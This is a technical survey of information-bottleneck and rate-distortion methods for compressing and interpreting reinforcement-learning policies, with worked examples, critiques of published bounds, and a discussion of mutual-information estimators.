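R(D) is the lowest rate any code can achieve with distortion at most D, and it falls as D increases. Minimising the rate plus β times the distortion finds the point where the slope of the R(D) curve is −β. At that point, a small increase in distortion lowers the rate by about β bits per unit of distortion. Sweeping β traces the curve if it has no straight segments.

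When the distortions are fixed, alternately updating the encoder and the codeword frequencies reaches the global optimum. This guarantee doesn't carry over to the bottleneck, because its distortion is the divergence D(π(·|h) ‖ p(·|z)), which depends on what each codeword predicts, and the third update changes those predictions. Tishby and colleagues note that this joint problem has no unique solution in general. Abel points to a proof by Mumey and Gedeon that a closely related problem is NP-hard, so a fast method guaranteed to find the best code is unlikely to exist. Running the loop from several starting points and keeping the result with the lowest objective is a sensible precaution.

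### Deterministic policies

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that if the policy always takes the same action in a given internal state, the curve is a straight rising line followed by a flat one. A code that reports the action exactly has a rate equal to the action's entropy and keeps all the information about the action. A code that reports the action half the time and otherwise shows a blank has half the rate and keeps half the information. Each bit of rate therefore adds one bit of prediction until the rate reaches the action's entropy, and further bits add nothing. For the T-maze agent, the rising line ends at 0.569 bits.

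Varying β can't trace such a line. By the data-processing inequality,

$$I(H;Z) - \beta I(Z;A) \;\ge\; (1-\beta)\, I(Z;A).$$

For β below 1, the right-hand side is never negative, so the constant code is optimal. For β above 1, the right-hand side is lowest when the code keeps all the information about the action, which copying the action achieves. At β = 1, every point on the sloping line is equally good. A sweep over a hundred values of β therefore produces two codes. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates the result case by case.

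Kolchinsky and colleagues propose a different objective that recovers the curve in every case. Squaring the rate is enough:

$$\min\; I(H;Z)^2 - \beta\, I(Z;A).$$

Along the sloping line both information terms equal some r, and r² − βr is smallest at r = β/2. Each β now picks out a different point, and for the T-maze β = 0.569 gives a code of about 0.28 bits. But this code may be the one that blanks out the action half the time. Kolchinsky and colleagues treat such trivial codes as a separate problem, because they exist at every point of the curve and an optimal code can still be uninteresting. For someone trying to understand the T-maze agent, the remedy gives finer control over the size of a code that still describes only the action. Including the code's own next value in the target is more useful, because the code then retains the cue.

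Almost deterministic policies have nearly the same problem. If the action differs from a deterministic one by a small amount ε, all the codes that a sweep finds lie within about −ε log ε of the corner where the two lines meet. Many trained policies are this close to deterministic, and sharp jumps in their curves come more from this than from any structure in the internal state.

### Compressing states against an expert

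Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, worked out in detail how to compress an environment's states against an expert's decisions. The abstract states play the role of codewords and the expert that of the frozen policy. Their ideal objective counts abstract states and adds the value lost:

$$J = |S_\phi| + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_E}(s) - V^{\pi_\phi}(\phi(s))\big],$$

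where φ maps a state to an abstract state, π_E is the expert's policy, π_φ is the policy on abstract states and V is the expected total reward. The average runs over the states the expert visits.

They knew of no efficient way to minimise J directly, so they used a bottleneck objective, the entropy of the abstract states plus β times the average divergence between the two policies. Two inequalities relate this objective to J. First, the number of abstract states with probability above a threshold δ is at most Ent(S_φ)/(δ log(1/δ)). Second, if the average divergence is at most k, the average loss of value is at most √(2k) times the largest possible value. Together, the inequalities bound J by a function of the bottleneck's two terms, though the second gives no information once k reaches ½.

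Both inequalities need correcting. With a single abstract state the entropy is zero, so the first inequality implies that there are no abstract states. Adding 1 to the bound fixes this. The second inequality is stated for any distribution over states, but it fails for some of them. If the distribution covers only the taxi's starting point, where the two policies agree, and they take different roads afterwards, the average divergence is zero but the loss of value is not. For the expert's long-run distribution of states, a similar argument bounds the loss by √(k/2)/(1 − γ) times the largest value, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99, this is 50 times weaker than the published bound.

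Their algorithm, DIBS, is the deterministic version of the loop. It randomly assigns states to abstract states, then repeatedly reassigns each state and recomputes the frequencies and the average policies. SIBS uses a probabilistic encoder instead. They tested both on Four Rooms, an 11 × 11 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right corner. Each move goes sideways 10% of the time. The expert follows the optimal policy, but has a 5% chance of taking a random action at each step.

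With β = 0, DIBS merged everything into one abstract state and the policy lost about 0.45 in value. With two abstract states, the policy was already nearly as good as the expert. In the paper's examples, DIBS found four abstract states at β = 1, five at β = 2 and nine at β = 20, and all three abstractions were good enough to solve the task. The Atari game Breakout has too many states to list, so the paper uses neural networks for it instead.

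DIBS improved quickly as β rose from 0 to 1, while SIBS showed almost no improvement until β = 1. Abel and colleagues suspect that probabilistic abstractions are harder to search, but the data-processing inequality gives a simpler explanation. It implies that a single abstract state minimises the SIBS objective for β up to 1. The same solution minimises the DIBS objective, because the entropy of the abstract states is never below their rate. SIBS was therefore reaching the correct solution, and DIBS was stopping before it reached the minimum of its objective.

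The four-state example shows how this can happen. If DIBS starts with all four states apart, the codewords are equally common and each state has zero divergence from its own codeword, so no state moves for any β above zero. At β = 2, DIBS would stay at an objective of 0.469, although the pairing achieves −0.427. So the measured DIBS curve depends on the random start as well as on the trade-off. The abstractions it found are still useful, but people shouldn't read the smooth rise between 0 and 1 as a property of the expert.

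### Separate rates for states and actions

Merging states has a limit that Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, illustrates with walking. "Advance the free leg" means a right-leg command when the left leg is planted and a left-leg command when the right leg is planted. The two situations are equivalent, but a code that leaves the action labels alone has to keep them apart. Rosas compresses both states and actions, with an objective that charges for them separately:

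$$\min\; I(\bar S;S) + w\, I(\bar A;S,A \mid \bar S) + \beta\,\bar\Delta.$$

Here S̄ is the abstract state, Ā is the abstract action and w is the weight on action information relative to state information. The distortion Δ̄ is the average distance between a state-action pair and the pair that represents it. Two pairs are close if they give similar immediate rewards and lead to similar next states. This distance is a bisimulation metric, which is zero only when the two pairs are interchangeable for planning.

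The main theorem bounds the worst error in an agent's estimate of optimal value:

$$\max_s |\hat V(s) - V^*(s)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\big).$$

The learning error is how much one more planning update would change the agent's values on the abstract problem. The abstraction error is the largest expected distance between a state and the states the code confuses it with. Once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, more planning at the same resolution can at best halve the bound. The refinement rule is therefore to start with a coarse code, plan until the two errors are about equal, then raise β and continue from the current solution.

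Rosas tested the rule on problems small enough to compute exactly, with known rewards and transitions and a discount of 0.95. The table gives the size of three compressions as a fraction of the original number of state-action pairs. State bisimulation merges only states that are exactly equivalent under every action. An MDP homomorphism also allows relabelling of actions. The adaptive figures are effective sizes, 2 to the power of the rate, for the first code whose policy was optimal.

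| Task | State-action pairs | State bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Adaptive code | State part × action part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 | 0.368 × 0.864 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 | 0.665 × 0.239 |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.373 × 0.357 |

Most of the saving comes from states in Four Rooms and from actions in Taxi, because picking up and dropping off matter only in a few places in Taxi. In DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key before it can open a door, the saving comes from both. The adaptive codes are smaller than the exact ones because they can distort values as long as the best action stays the same.

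A fourth task, SysAdmin, has a ring of machines that fail more often when their neighbours are down, and the agent can reboot one machine at a time. As the ring grew, the code needed a smaller fraction of the state-action information to reach 99% of the best return. Rosas also found that, averaged over rings of two to seven machines, the code held 1.20 bits about the pattern of failures among neighbouring triples and 0.97 bits about the number of failed machines. An explanation of a policy needs measurements like these, although a probe for a chosen feature can't reveal features that nobody thought to test.

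The experiments are narrower than the theory. They set w to 1 and fit one joint code, so Rosas measured the split between states and actions afterwards rather than controlling it. The switching rule uses the average distortion, but the theorem needs the worst case. When all states are equally likely, the worst case can exceed such an average by a factor of up to the number of states. The code describes what matters for planning in the environment, so it would not capture a quirk of one particular policy.

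### Simplifying the policy instead

A different line of work penalises I(S;A), the information between the state and the action. The psychologists Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman called this idea policy compression and developed it to explain how people choose with limited mental resources. I(S;A) is the policy's complexity, which is zero if the policy acts the same way in every state and grows as its actions depend more on the state. The four-state policy has a complexity of 0.766 bits.

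A post-hoc bottleneck keeps the code's information about the action high, whereas the penalty lowers the state's own information about the action and so changes the agent's behavior. For the four-state policy, the penalty might replace the probabilities 1 and 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.75. The resulting policy would be simpler but would explain nothing about the original.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, built the penalty into SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns the value of actions by trial and error. At each step the agent loses reward in proportion to log π(a|s) − log p(a), where p(a) is a running average of how often it takes each action. The penalty is small for an action that the agent takes in every state and large for one that it reserves for a particular state. Their weight multiplies the penalty, so larger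 values mean simpler policies.

They trained agents on two small grids: Frozen Lake, where the agent avoids holes, and Cliff Walking, where it avoids a cliff edge. They varied the penalty weight from 0 to 5, with 50 random seeds. Return rose with complexity in both grids. When the layout changed during training, agents with a stronger penalty lost less return at first but ended with lower returns.

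Wu and Sims predicted reaction times rather than measuring them in people. They set the time in each state to a constant plus a multiple of the divergence between the policy there and the average action frequencies, and chose both constants arbitrarily. The finding that stronger penalties give faster reactions therefore follows largely from the definition. The map of divergences is still informative because it stays high near holes, near the goal and along the cliff, where the agent's choice depends most on its location. An engineer could compute the same map for a frozen policy and use it to decide which internal states to examine more closely.

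### Choosing β

Published values of β are hard to compare. In the bottleneck, β weighs bits against bits. In Rosas's objective, it weighs bits against a distance in units of reward, and Wu and Sims apply their weight to the information term. A value that works for one policy is also a poor guide for another, because the useful range depends on how deterministic the policy is. The constant code stops being optimal at β = 1.22 in the four-state example and at exactly β = 1 for a deterministic policy.

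Computing the whole curve is more informative, starting each run from the solution at the previous β as Rosas does, and then picking a point by its rate and loss. One criterion is a limit on the loss. If an observer may lose at most 0.06 bits per decision, the pairing is good enough for the four-state policy, since it loses 0.052. Another criterion is stability across β. The best code barely changes from β = 3 to about 13.5, which suggests that two codewords describe a real division in the policy's behaviour. A code that appears only in a narrow range of β is more likely to be an artifact of the chosen weight. Neither criterion protects rare states, so the worst divergence in any single state should be reported with the average.

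The amount of data also matters. Abel gave abstractions computed at values of β from 0.01 to 100 to a learning agent in Four Rooms. Within 100 episodes, the agent did best with β = 1 and learned more slowly with smaller or larger values. Given 1,000 episodes, an agent with no abstraction eventually overtook all the others. A frozen policy has no learning error, but action frequencies estimated from few recorded decisions have sampling error, which has a similar effect. Once the loss is smaller than this error, raising β further adds codewords that describe noise in the recordings.

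## Neural bottlenecks trained with variational bounds

The table-based loop stores a row of probabilities for every internal state. This fails when the internal state is a vector of continuous numbers, because the policy almost never produces the same vector twice and a table fitted to recorded states has no row for a new one. Two neural networks can replace the tables. An encoder maps any internal state to a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder maps any code to a prediction of the action.

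Both mutual informations in the objective depend on averages over every internal state that could have produced a given code, and these averages require too much computation for a large network. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each mutual information with a bound that can be estimated from samples alone. The bounds are called variational because they replace a distribution that is impractical to compute with one that is easy to compute. The paper used images and labels, but the derivation is the same for internal states and actions.

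### Two bounds

The prediction term is I(Z;A) = Ent(A) − Ent(A|Z). The second entropy uses the best possible prediction p(a|z), and a decoder network supplies some other prediction q(a|z). Its average log-probability can't exceed that of the best prediction, because the difference between them is a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(a|z)] - \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a|z)] = \mathbb{E}_z\, D\big(p(\cdot|z)\,\|\,q(\cdot|z)\big) \ge 0.$$

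The decoder therefore bounds the information from below:

$$I(Z;A) \ge \mathrm{Ent}(A) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a|z)].$$

In the four-state example, the pairwise merge keeps 0.714 bits about the action, and its best decoder predicts left with probability 0.95 or 0.05. A decoder that predicted 0.9 or 0.1 would give a lower bound of 0.690 bits. Training the decoder raises the bound towards the true value.

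The rate is the average divergence between the encoder's distribution for one internal state, p(z|h), and the overall distribution of codes, p(z). The overall distribution is the hard part. Alemi and colleagues replace it with a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_h\, D\big(p(z|h)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = I(H;Z) + D\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big) \ge I(H;Z).$$

The left side bounds the rate from above, and the excess is the divergence between the codes the encoder really produces and the prior.

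### The loss for a frozen policy

Dividing the bottleneck objective by β puts the weight λ = 1/β on the rate. With both bounds in place, the loss for a post-hoc code is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h,z}\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|h)\,\|\,q(\cdot|z)\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_h\, D\big(p(z|h)\,\|\,r(z)\big).$$

The first term compares the frozen policy's action probabilities with the decoder's, and the second penalizes the information in the code. Alemi and colleagues have one known label for each image, so their first term is the negative log-probability that the decoder gives that label. A frozen policy provides the whole action distribution, so the divergence can be computed directly. This avoids the noise of sampling an action and, on average, changes the loss only by the constant Ent(A|H).

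Alemi and colleagues write β for this λ, whereas *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) uses the same loss but puts β on the prediction term.

Substituting the two bounds shows exactly what the loss contains:

$$L = \big[I(H;A) - I(Z;A)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z D\big(p(\cdot|z)\,\|\,q(\cdot|z)\big) + \lambda\big[I(H;Z) + D(p(z)\,\|\,r(z))\big].$$

The first bracket is the information the code loses, and the term after it is the decoder's error. The last bracket is the true rate plus the mismatch with the prior. The decoder's error and the mismatch cannot be negative, so on the states used to compute it, the loss can be above the code's true objective value but never below it.

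Robots often have continuous actions, such as the force on each joint. If the policy and the decoder are both Gaussian with the same fixed noise, the divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their mean actions. A squared-error loss can therefore serve as the prediction term.

### What one Gaussian unit costs

Alemi and colleagues' encoder outputs two numbers for each unit of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the unit's value is a random draw from that normal distribution. The prior is a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The divergence then has a closed form, which in bits is

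$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 e\,\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1\big) - \log_2\sigma.$$

A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every internal state has a KL penalty of zero and carries no information about that state, because its value is pure noise. A unit with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of about 1.18 bits, of which 0.72 come from moving the mean away from zero and 0.46 from narrowing the noise. Penalties add across units when the encoder samples them independently.

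In the earlier example, the policy has two equally likely internal states and goes left with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Suppose the encoder uses one unit with standard deviation 0.5 and mean +1 for the first state and −1 for the second. The two distributions overlap only slightly, and with the best decoder the code loses 0.039 of the 0.531 bits of information the state carries about the action. The KL penalty is 1.18 bits in either state. Two states can't carry more than 1 bit, so the bound is already loose.

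With λ = 0.1, this code has a loss of 0.039 + 0.118 = 0.157 bits, while a code that ignores the state has a loss of 0.531 bits. The two losses are equal at λ ≈ 0.42. For larger λ, the encoder can still do better than ignoring the state by moving the means closer together and widening the noise. Above λ = 0.64 it can't, because no code for this policy keeps more than 0.64 bits about the action per bit of rate. The best unit then has the same distribution as the prior in every state.

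### Training, step by step

1. Let the frozen policy act, and record each internal state together with the action probabilities. Set some whole episodes aside for testing, since neighbouring steps of one episode are too alike to test each other.
2. Feed a batch of recorded states to the encoder, which outputs μ and σ for each unit.
3. Draw a number ε from a standard normal distribution for each unit, and set z = μ + σε.
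4. Feed z to the decoder, which outputs action probabilities.
5. Compute the divergence between the policy's probabilities and the decoder's, add λ times the price of the units, and average over the batch.
6. Adjust the weights of the encoder and decoder to lower this loss. Leave the policy's weights alone.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the loss on the test episodes stops falling, then start again with another λ.

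Step 3 is the reparameterisation trick. The randomness comes from ε, which doesn't depend on any weight, so raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01. Training can therefore backpropagate through the random draw to the encoder weights, and Alemi and colleagues note that a single draw per input gives an unbiased gradient. For evaluation they averaged the predictions from twelve draws, which was enough to get the benefit of averaging.

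On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method was tested with a code of 256 units and a simple linear decoder. With the compression weight λ at 0.001, the error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came with λ between 0.001 and 0.01, where the variational bound on the code's information was between 10 and 100 bits. Identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.32 bits, so the weight that predicts best on new images leaves a code much larger than the label requires. Someone who wants a small code to read has to raise λ and accept some loss of accuracy.

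When λ exceeded about 0.01, the error rose sharply. Alemi and colleagues explain that the code then held less than the 3.32 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. But because the image determines the label, the exact objective keeps all the label information until λ reaches 1, so the early failure must come from the approximations or from training. With a two-unit code, predictions were still good at λ = 0.1, so the critical value also depends on the design of the code. A sharp change in a trained code at some λ is therefore weak evidence of structure in the policy unless it recurs with other encoders.

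### Limiting what the policy uses of its goal

When a bottleneck is built into the policy, reward usually replaces the prediction term because there is no frozen distribution to match. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times an information penalty, so λ is measured in reward per bit.

*InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) penalizes the information that a policy uses from only one input, the goal. The agent receives this goal, such as the location of an object, at the start of each episode. The method limits I(A;G|S), the information that the action A reveals about the goal G when the state S is already known. The encoder reads the state and the goal, and the decoder chooses the action from the state and the code. By the data-processing inequality, the code holds at least as much information about the goal as the action reveals when the state is known, so limiting the code's information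 also limits the action's. The penalty is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal prior, as in Alemi and colleagues' loss.

The quantity being limited equals the average divergence between the policy's action probabilities for the actual goal and its action probabilities averaged over all goals, which form a default policy. Goyal and colleagues use the term "decision states" for places where this divergence is high. In the T-maze, where the goal is the treasure's side, only the junction is a decision state.

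The experiments used grid worlds of connected rooms where the agent sees only its surroundings. In one task, the agent had to find an object in one of the outer rooms. It was trained on small rooms and tested on larger ones.

| Agent, trained on the smallest rooms | Success, medium rooms | Success, large rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal-conditioned agent | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot's network with λ = 0 | 44% | 24% |
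| InfoBot | 81% | 61% |

The middle row shows that the gain came from the penalty on information rather than the extra layers. The experiment compares no penalty with a single chosen penalty, so it gives little evidence of how behaviour changes as λ rises. In the object task, the limited agents headed straight from doorway to doorway, and in a task with a chain of rooms they followed the walls.

Goyal and colleagues then froze the encoder and gave a new agent a bonus for visiting decision states. With five rooms in a chain, this agent reached the goal 85% of the time, compared with 54% for an agent with a curiosity bonus and 0% for one with a bonus for visiting rarely visited places. With three rooms, the agents with the other two bonuses did slightly better, at 95% compared with 90%.

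The map of decision states is the most useful part for explaining a policy, because it shows where the agent uses its goal. Like the divergence map of Wu and Sims, it can be computed without a bottleneck, since the default policy of a frozen agent is the average of its action probabilities over the goals. The code reveals little about the rest of the internal state, because the policy has unlimited access to S.

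### Limiting bits over a whole episode

A fixed prior charges the agent for the same information at every step. If a car is 40 metres ahead now, it will be about 40 metres ahead a moment later, and an agent that remembers this needs few new bits. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limit the information over a whole episode by training the prior to predict the next code from the present code and action. The agent's reward at each step becomes

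$$\tilde r = r + \lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t) - \log \phi(z_{t+1}|s_{t+1})\big],$$

where φ is the encoder, which reads the current observation s, and m is the prior. The agent pays for the bits in the new code and gets a refund for those that the prior predicted. It can lower the price by learning a more predictable code or by moving to more predictable situations.

Eysenbach and colleagues set a limit of C bits per episode instead of choosing λ by hand. Training raises λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. The same method would suit a post-hoc code, since a limit in bits is easier to interpret than a weight.

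For the T-maze policy with a nine-step corridor, a predictive prior reduces the total code length over ten decisions from 14.7 bits to about 5.5. With a fixed prior, which encodes each codeword separately, the four-codeword code takes 1.469 bits per decision. With a predictive prior, the first codeword takes 1 bit, for the cue. Over the next nine decisions, the "forward" codeword for that cue is followed by itself eight times, at 0.17 bits each, and by the turn once, at 3.17 bits. The cue is encoded only once, and most of the remaining bits come from uncertainty about when the junction will come. This example needs an encoder that reads the policy's memory, as a post-hoc encoder does, whereas the encoder of Eysenbach and colleagues reads only the current observation.

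Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with three bottlenecks that use a fixed prior: the standard version, one that includes the information penalty in the reward, and one that adds a recurrent memory. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, at 0.3 bits per observation, their agent had a return of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the recurrent version and about 530 for the other two. The recurrent version could in principle learn the same strategy, but they suspect that recurrent networks are harder to train.

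The compressed codes were sparse, which makes them easier to interpret. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, an uncompressed policy used all 50 units of its code. A policy limited to 10 bits used 10 units, and one limited to 0.3 bits used 2.

Compression also changed how the policies behaved. In a driving simulation, policies with fewer bits overtook fewer cars, because overtaking requires precise information about where the other cars are. In a second version where the car had to stay in its lane, the compressed policy kept more than 30 metres behind the car in front and used more bits whenever another car came within 15 metres. The number of bits used at each step shows when the policy depends on what it observes, as the map of decision states does.

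Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops observing and lets the prior predict its codes loses at most √(C/2) times the largest possible return. This bound is trivial once C reaches 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) per episode, which an agent using 0.3 bits per observation passes after about ten observations. The experiments support the claim better than the theorem does. When a large share of the observations was hidden, their agents kept more of their return than the alternatives did.

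### Compressing features and memories

Robots often learn by behaviour cloning, or imitating recorded demonstrations. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a bottleneck to this training. Separate encoders process the robot's camera images, joint positions and language instructions, and their outputs are joined into a feature vector X. A fusion network turns X into the code Z, and a last network turns Z into an action. The loss is the squared difference from the demonstrator's action plus λ times an estimate of I(X;Z), the information Z keeps about X. These intermediate features are closer to the policy's internal state than the goal, which is the input InfoBot's penalty applies to.

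The estimate comes from a separate network that learns to distinguish matching pairs of X and Z from shuffled ones, and it needs no prior. The network's success gives a lower bound on the information between X and Z. Penalising a lower bound is risky because the bound can fall while the information stays the same. Alemi and colleagues' penalty is an upper bound, so reducing it does limit the information.

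Bai and colleagues tested four network designs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows language instructions. The average success rate over 40 tasks rose for all four designs.

| Network that combines the features | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 16.8% | 25.7% |
| Recurrent network | 15.4% | 20.5% |
| Transformer over time | 48.4% | 52.6% |
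| Transformers over images and time | 48.2% | 53.8% |

On the tasks that differ only in their goal, the last design's success rate rose from 76.2% to 83.8%, and the estimated I(X;Z) fell to a quarter of its previous value. On CortexBench, a set of single-task benchmarks, the average gains for six image encoders were smaller, from 1.3 to 4.7 percentage points.

They tried λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 on LIBERO. Success improved within a range of values, with a peak that varied by task group, and values near 0.0001 gave steady gains. They chose λ separately for each task or group of tasks, but the networks without a bottleneck have no such setting to tune. On CortexBench they also reported each network's best epoch. Some of the smaller gains could therefore come from selection. Results also varied widely between runs. For example, the feedforward network with the bottleneck had a success rate of 27.7%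 on the goal tasks, with a standard deviation of 12 points over three runs.

*High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest example of a method that compresses a recurrent memory. Several agents cooperate, and each has its own recurrent network with a memory of what it has seen. An encoder turns each agent's memory into a noisy code, and a decoder uses the code to predict that agent's part of the best joint action, the combination of actions with the highest estimated value for the team. The loss has the same form as Alemi and colleagues' loss, with the agent's part of the best joint action as the label. Xu and colleagues print the lower bound on the prediction term with the wrong sign, but the loss they train on is correct.

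During training, the codes and the overall state of the game determine how much credit each agent and each group of agents gets for the team's value. The agents act using only their own memories and value estimates, without the codes. The codes still affect the agents, because Xu and colleagues train all the networks together on the sum of the usual value-learning loss and the bottleneck loss. In StarCraft II battles, removing the bottleneck slowed learning and lowered the final results.

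The word "interpretable" in the title refers to the credits. In a battle of five marines against six, two pairs of agents that concentrated their fire on one enemy had credits of 3.88 and 3.34, and an agent that retreated with low health had a credit of 0.55. The credits measure how much each group contributed. Finding out what an agent's memory held, or which parts of it the code kept, would require inspecting the code itself.

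### A frozen agent with a compressed input

Language-model agents often call tools such as search engines, and the returned text quickly fills their input. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compresses each tool result into a few latent tokens, vectors that the agent reads in place of words. A smaller language model reads the task, the agent's current reasoning and the tool result, and an added layer turns its output into these vectors.

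The main term of the training loss is the divergence between the frozen agent's next-action distribution with the full tool result and its distribution with the compressed one. The post-hoc loss has the same first term, with the divergence taken in the same direction. A second term in the training loss rewards predicting the action that the recorded agent took. The gradient passes through the agent, but only the compressor's weights change.

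Liu and colleagues, however, compress the agent's input to save time and money. Their loss does not penalize the amount of information kept. The code has a fixed number of latent tokens, no matter how many relevant facts the tool result contains. They trained separate compressors with 8 to 128 tokens. On one set of questions, the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the given answer and the correct one, rose from 26.3 to 31.5 as the number of tokens grew.

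In tests on four question-answering benchmarks with two pairs of models, compression reduced the agents' total token use by 70% to 89% and their running time by 24% to 56%. Liu and colleagues also trained the same compressor to reconstruct the text of the tool result. With codes of the same size, this version had an F1 score of 20.8 on those questions, compared with 31.5 for the version trained to preserve the agent's next action.

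The compressed agents also answered more questions correctly than the same agents with the full text. In the largest case, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 11.0% to 25.7%. This helps users, but it is a problem for anyone using the code to explain the original agent, because a code that preserved every decision would leave the score unchanged. In one example, the agent with the full text answered "Mid-Century Modern", while the compressed agent gave the correct answer, "Scandinavian design", so an engineer studying the compressed agent to learn why the original made that mistake would not find the mistake there.

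Still, the method could be adapted to an internal state. An encoder could compress the activations of one layer, a decoder could reconstruct the activations from the code, and the frozen later layers could compute the action from them. Adding a penalty on the information in the code would restore the rate term. Because the later layers would help decode the code into an action, a code that kept only information those layers ignore would score badly.

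### What a built-in bottleneck reveals about other policies

A built-in bottleneck can show that a task needs little information. The Walker agent reached a return of 3,562 using 0.3 bits per observation, so that return doesn't require more, even if an ordinary policy uses extra bits. But a low return under a bottleneck doesn't prove that the task needs more information. The recurrent alternative reached only 1,978 at the same rate, and someone who had run only that experiment might have concluded that higher returns need more bits. When reward falls as λ rises, the lost information may have been necessary, or training may have failed to find a good small code.

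A bottleneck reveals much more about the compressed policy than about the policy that training would have produced without it. For example, the compressed driving policy keeps 30 metres behind the car in front so that it doesn't need precise positions, but this explanation would be false of an uncompressed policy that overtakes. Compression can also change what a policy relies on without changing its reward. One taxi policy might find the station by its clock tower and another by the street signs, and a bottleneck favours whichever takes fewer bits to encode.

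More than one policy could count as the policy without the bottleneck. In the medium rooms, Goyal and colleagues' network with λ = 0 succeeded 44% of the time and the ordinary agent 56%, so adding the encoder alone changed the policy. Two ordinary policies trained from different random starting weights will also differ.

That last difference can serve as a baseline. An engineer can run the compressed and ordinary policies on the same recorded situations and compute the average divergence between their action probabilities, then do the same for two ordinary policies. If the compressed policy is no further from the ordinary ones than they are from each other, its code is a reasonable guess about what the ordinary policies track. Testing this guess requires fitting a post-hoc code to an ordinary policy's internal state.

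## Measuring the size of a code

Eysenbach and colleagues allowed their Walker agent 0.3 bits per observation. That figure is a variational rate, which is an upper bound on the information in a code. Other papers estimate the information by adding noise, binning, measuring distances between neighbouring samples or using a second neural network. The results of these methods can differ by several bits for the same code.

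### Infinite information

A deterministic encoder can carry infinite information about a continuous internal state, because each additional decimal place of a unit's value reveals a little more about the state. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that this happens with tanh, sigmoid and leaky-ReLU units. Step units take only a few values, which keeps the information finite but makes the bottleneck objective piecewise constant. Its gradient is then zero wherever it is defined, so gradient training can't use it to improve the weights.

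With a finite set of recordings, the measured rate is finite but just as uninformative. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), which computes exact values for networks with coarse activations, explains that a network with precise activations and random starting weights gives any two different inputs different activations with probability one. If an engineer records 4,096 distinct internal states, a deterministic encoder will almost always keep them all distinct, and the rate will be log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. With 8,192 recordings, the rate will be 13 bits.

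Binning rounds each unit's value to a grid before counting. A unit spread evenly between −1 and 1 measures 2 bits with bins 0.5 wide and 4.32 bits with bins 0.1 wide, and the figure keeps growing as the bins shrink, until every recording has its own bin. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) points out that bins wider than the gaps between clusters put most points together and bring the estimate close to zero. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, re-examined earlier work in which binned information fell while a network trained. The true value in those networks was constant or infinite, so the fall had to come from the estimate. They found that the binned figure tracks how tightly the activations cluster, a useful but different quantity.

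Adding noise to the code makes the information finite, and the amount of noise determines how much information there is. For example, the earlier policy has two equally likely internal states, and its one-unit code has mean +1 for one state and −1 for the other. The variational rate for this code uses the standard normal prior from the previous section.

| Standard deviation of the noise | True I(H;Z), bits | Variational rate, bits |
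|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.89 |

The excess in the last column is the mismatch between the codes and the prior. With noise of 2 the unit carries almost no information about the state, yet its variational rate is higher than with noise of 0.5, so the two columns give opposite rankings of these codes. Training discourages such settings because the loss also penalises the mismatch, but you can't tell from the loss alone how much of the rate is mismatch.

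The noise also has to be part of the code that the decoder reads. Otherwise, the measured size is that of a code nobody uses. Goldfeld and colleagues put the noise inside the network for this reason. Their digit classifier made about 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with noise of 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of 0.5, so a little noise did no visible harm. Their theorem required 4 billion samples to measure the size with an absolute error of about 0.8, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference.

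### Counting neighbours

The most common estimator for continuous data comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, and its usual name is KSG. It takes n recorded pairs (x, y), for example an internal state and its code. For each pair it finds the k-th nearest other pair, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distances in x and in y. It then counts how many other samples lie within that radius in x alone, N_x, and in y alone, N_y. The estimate is

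$$\hat I = \psi(k)+\psi(n)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\psi(N_{x,i}+1)+\psi(N_{y,i}+1)\big],$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If x nearly determines y, samples that are close in x are close in y as well, both counts stay near k, and the estimate is high.

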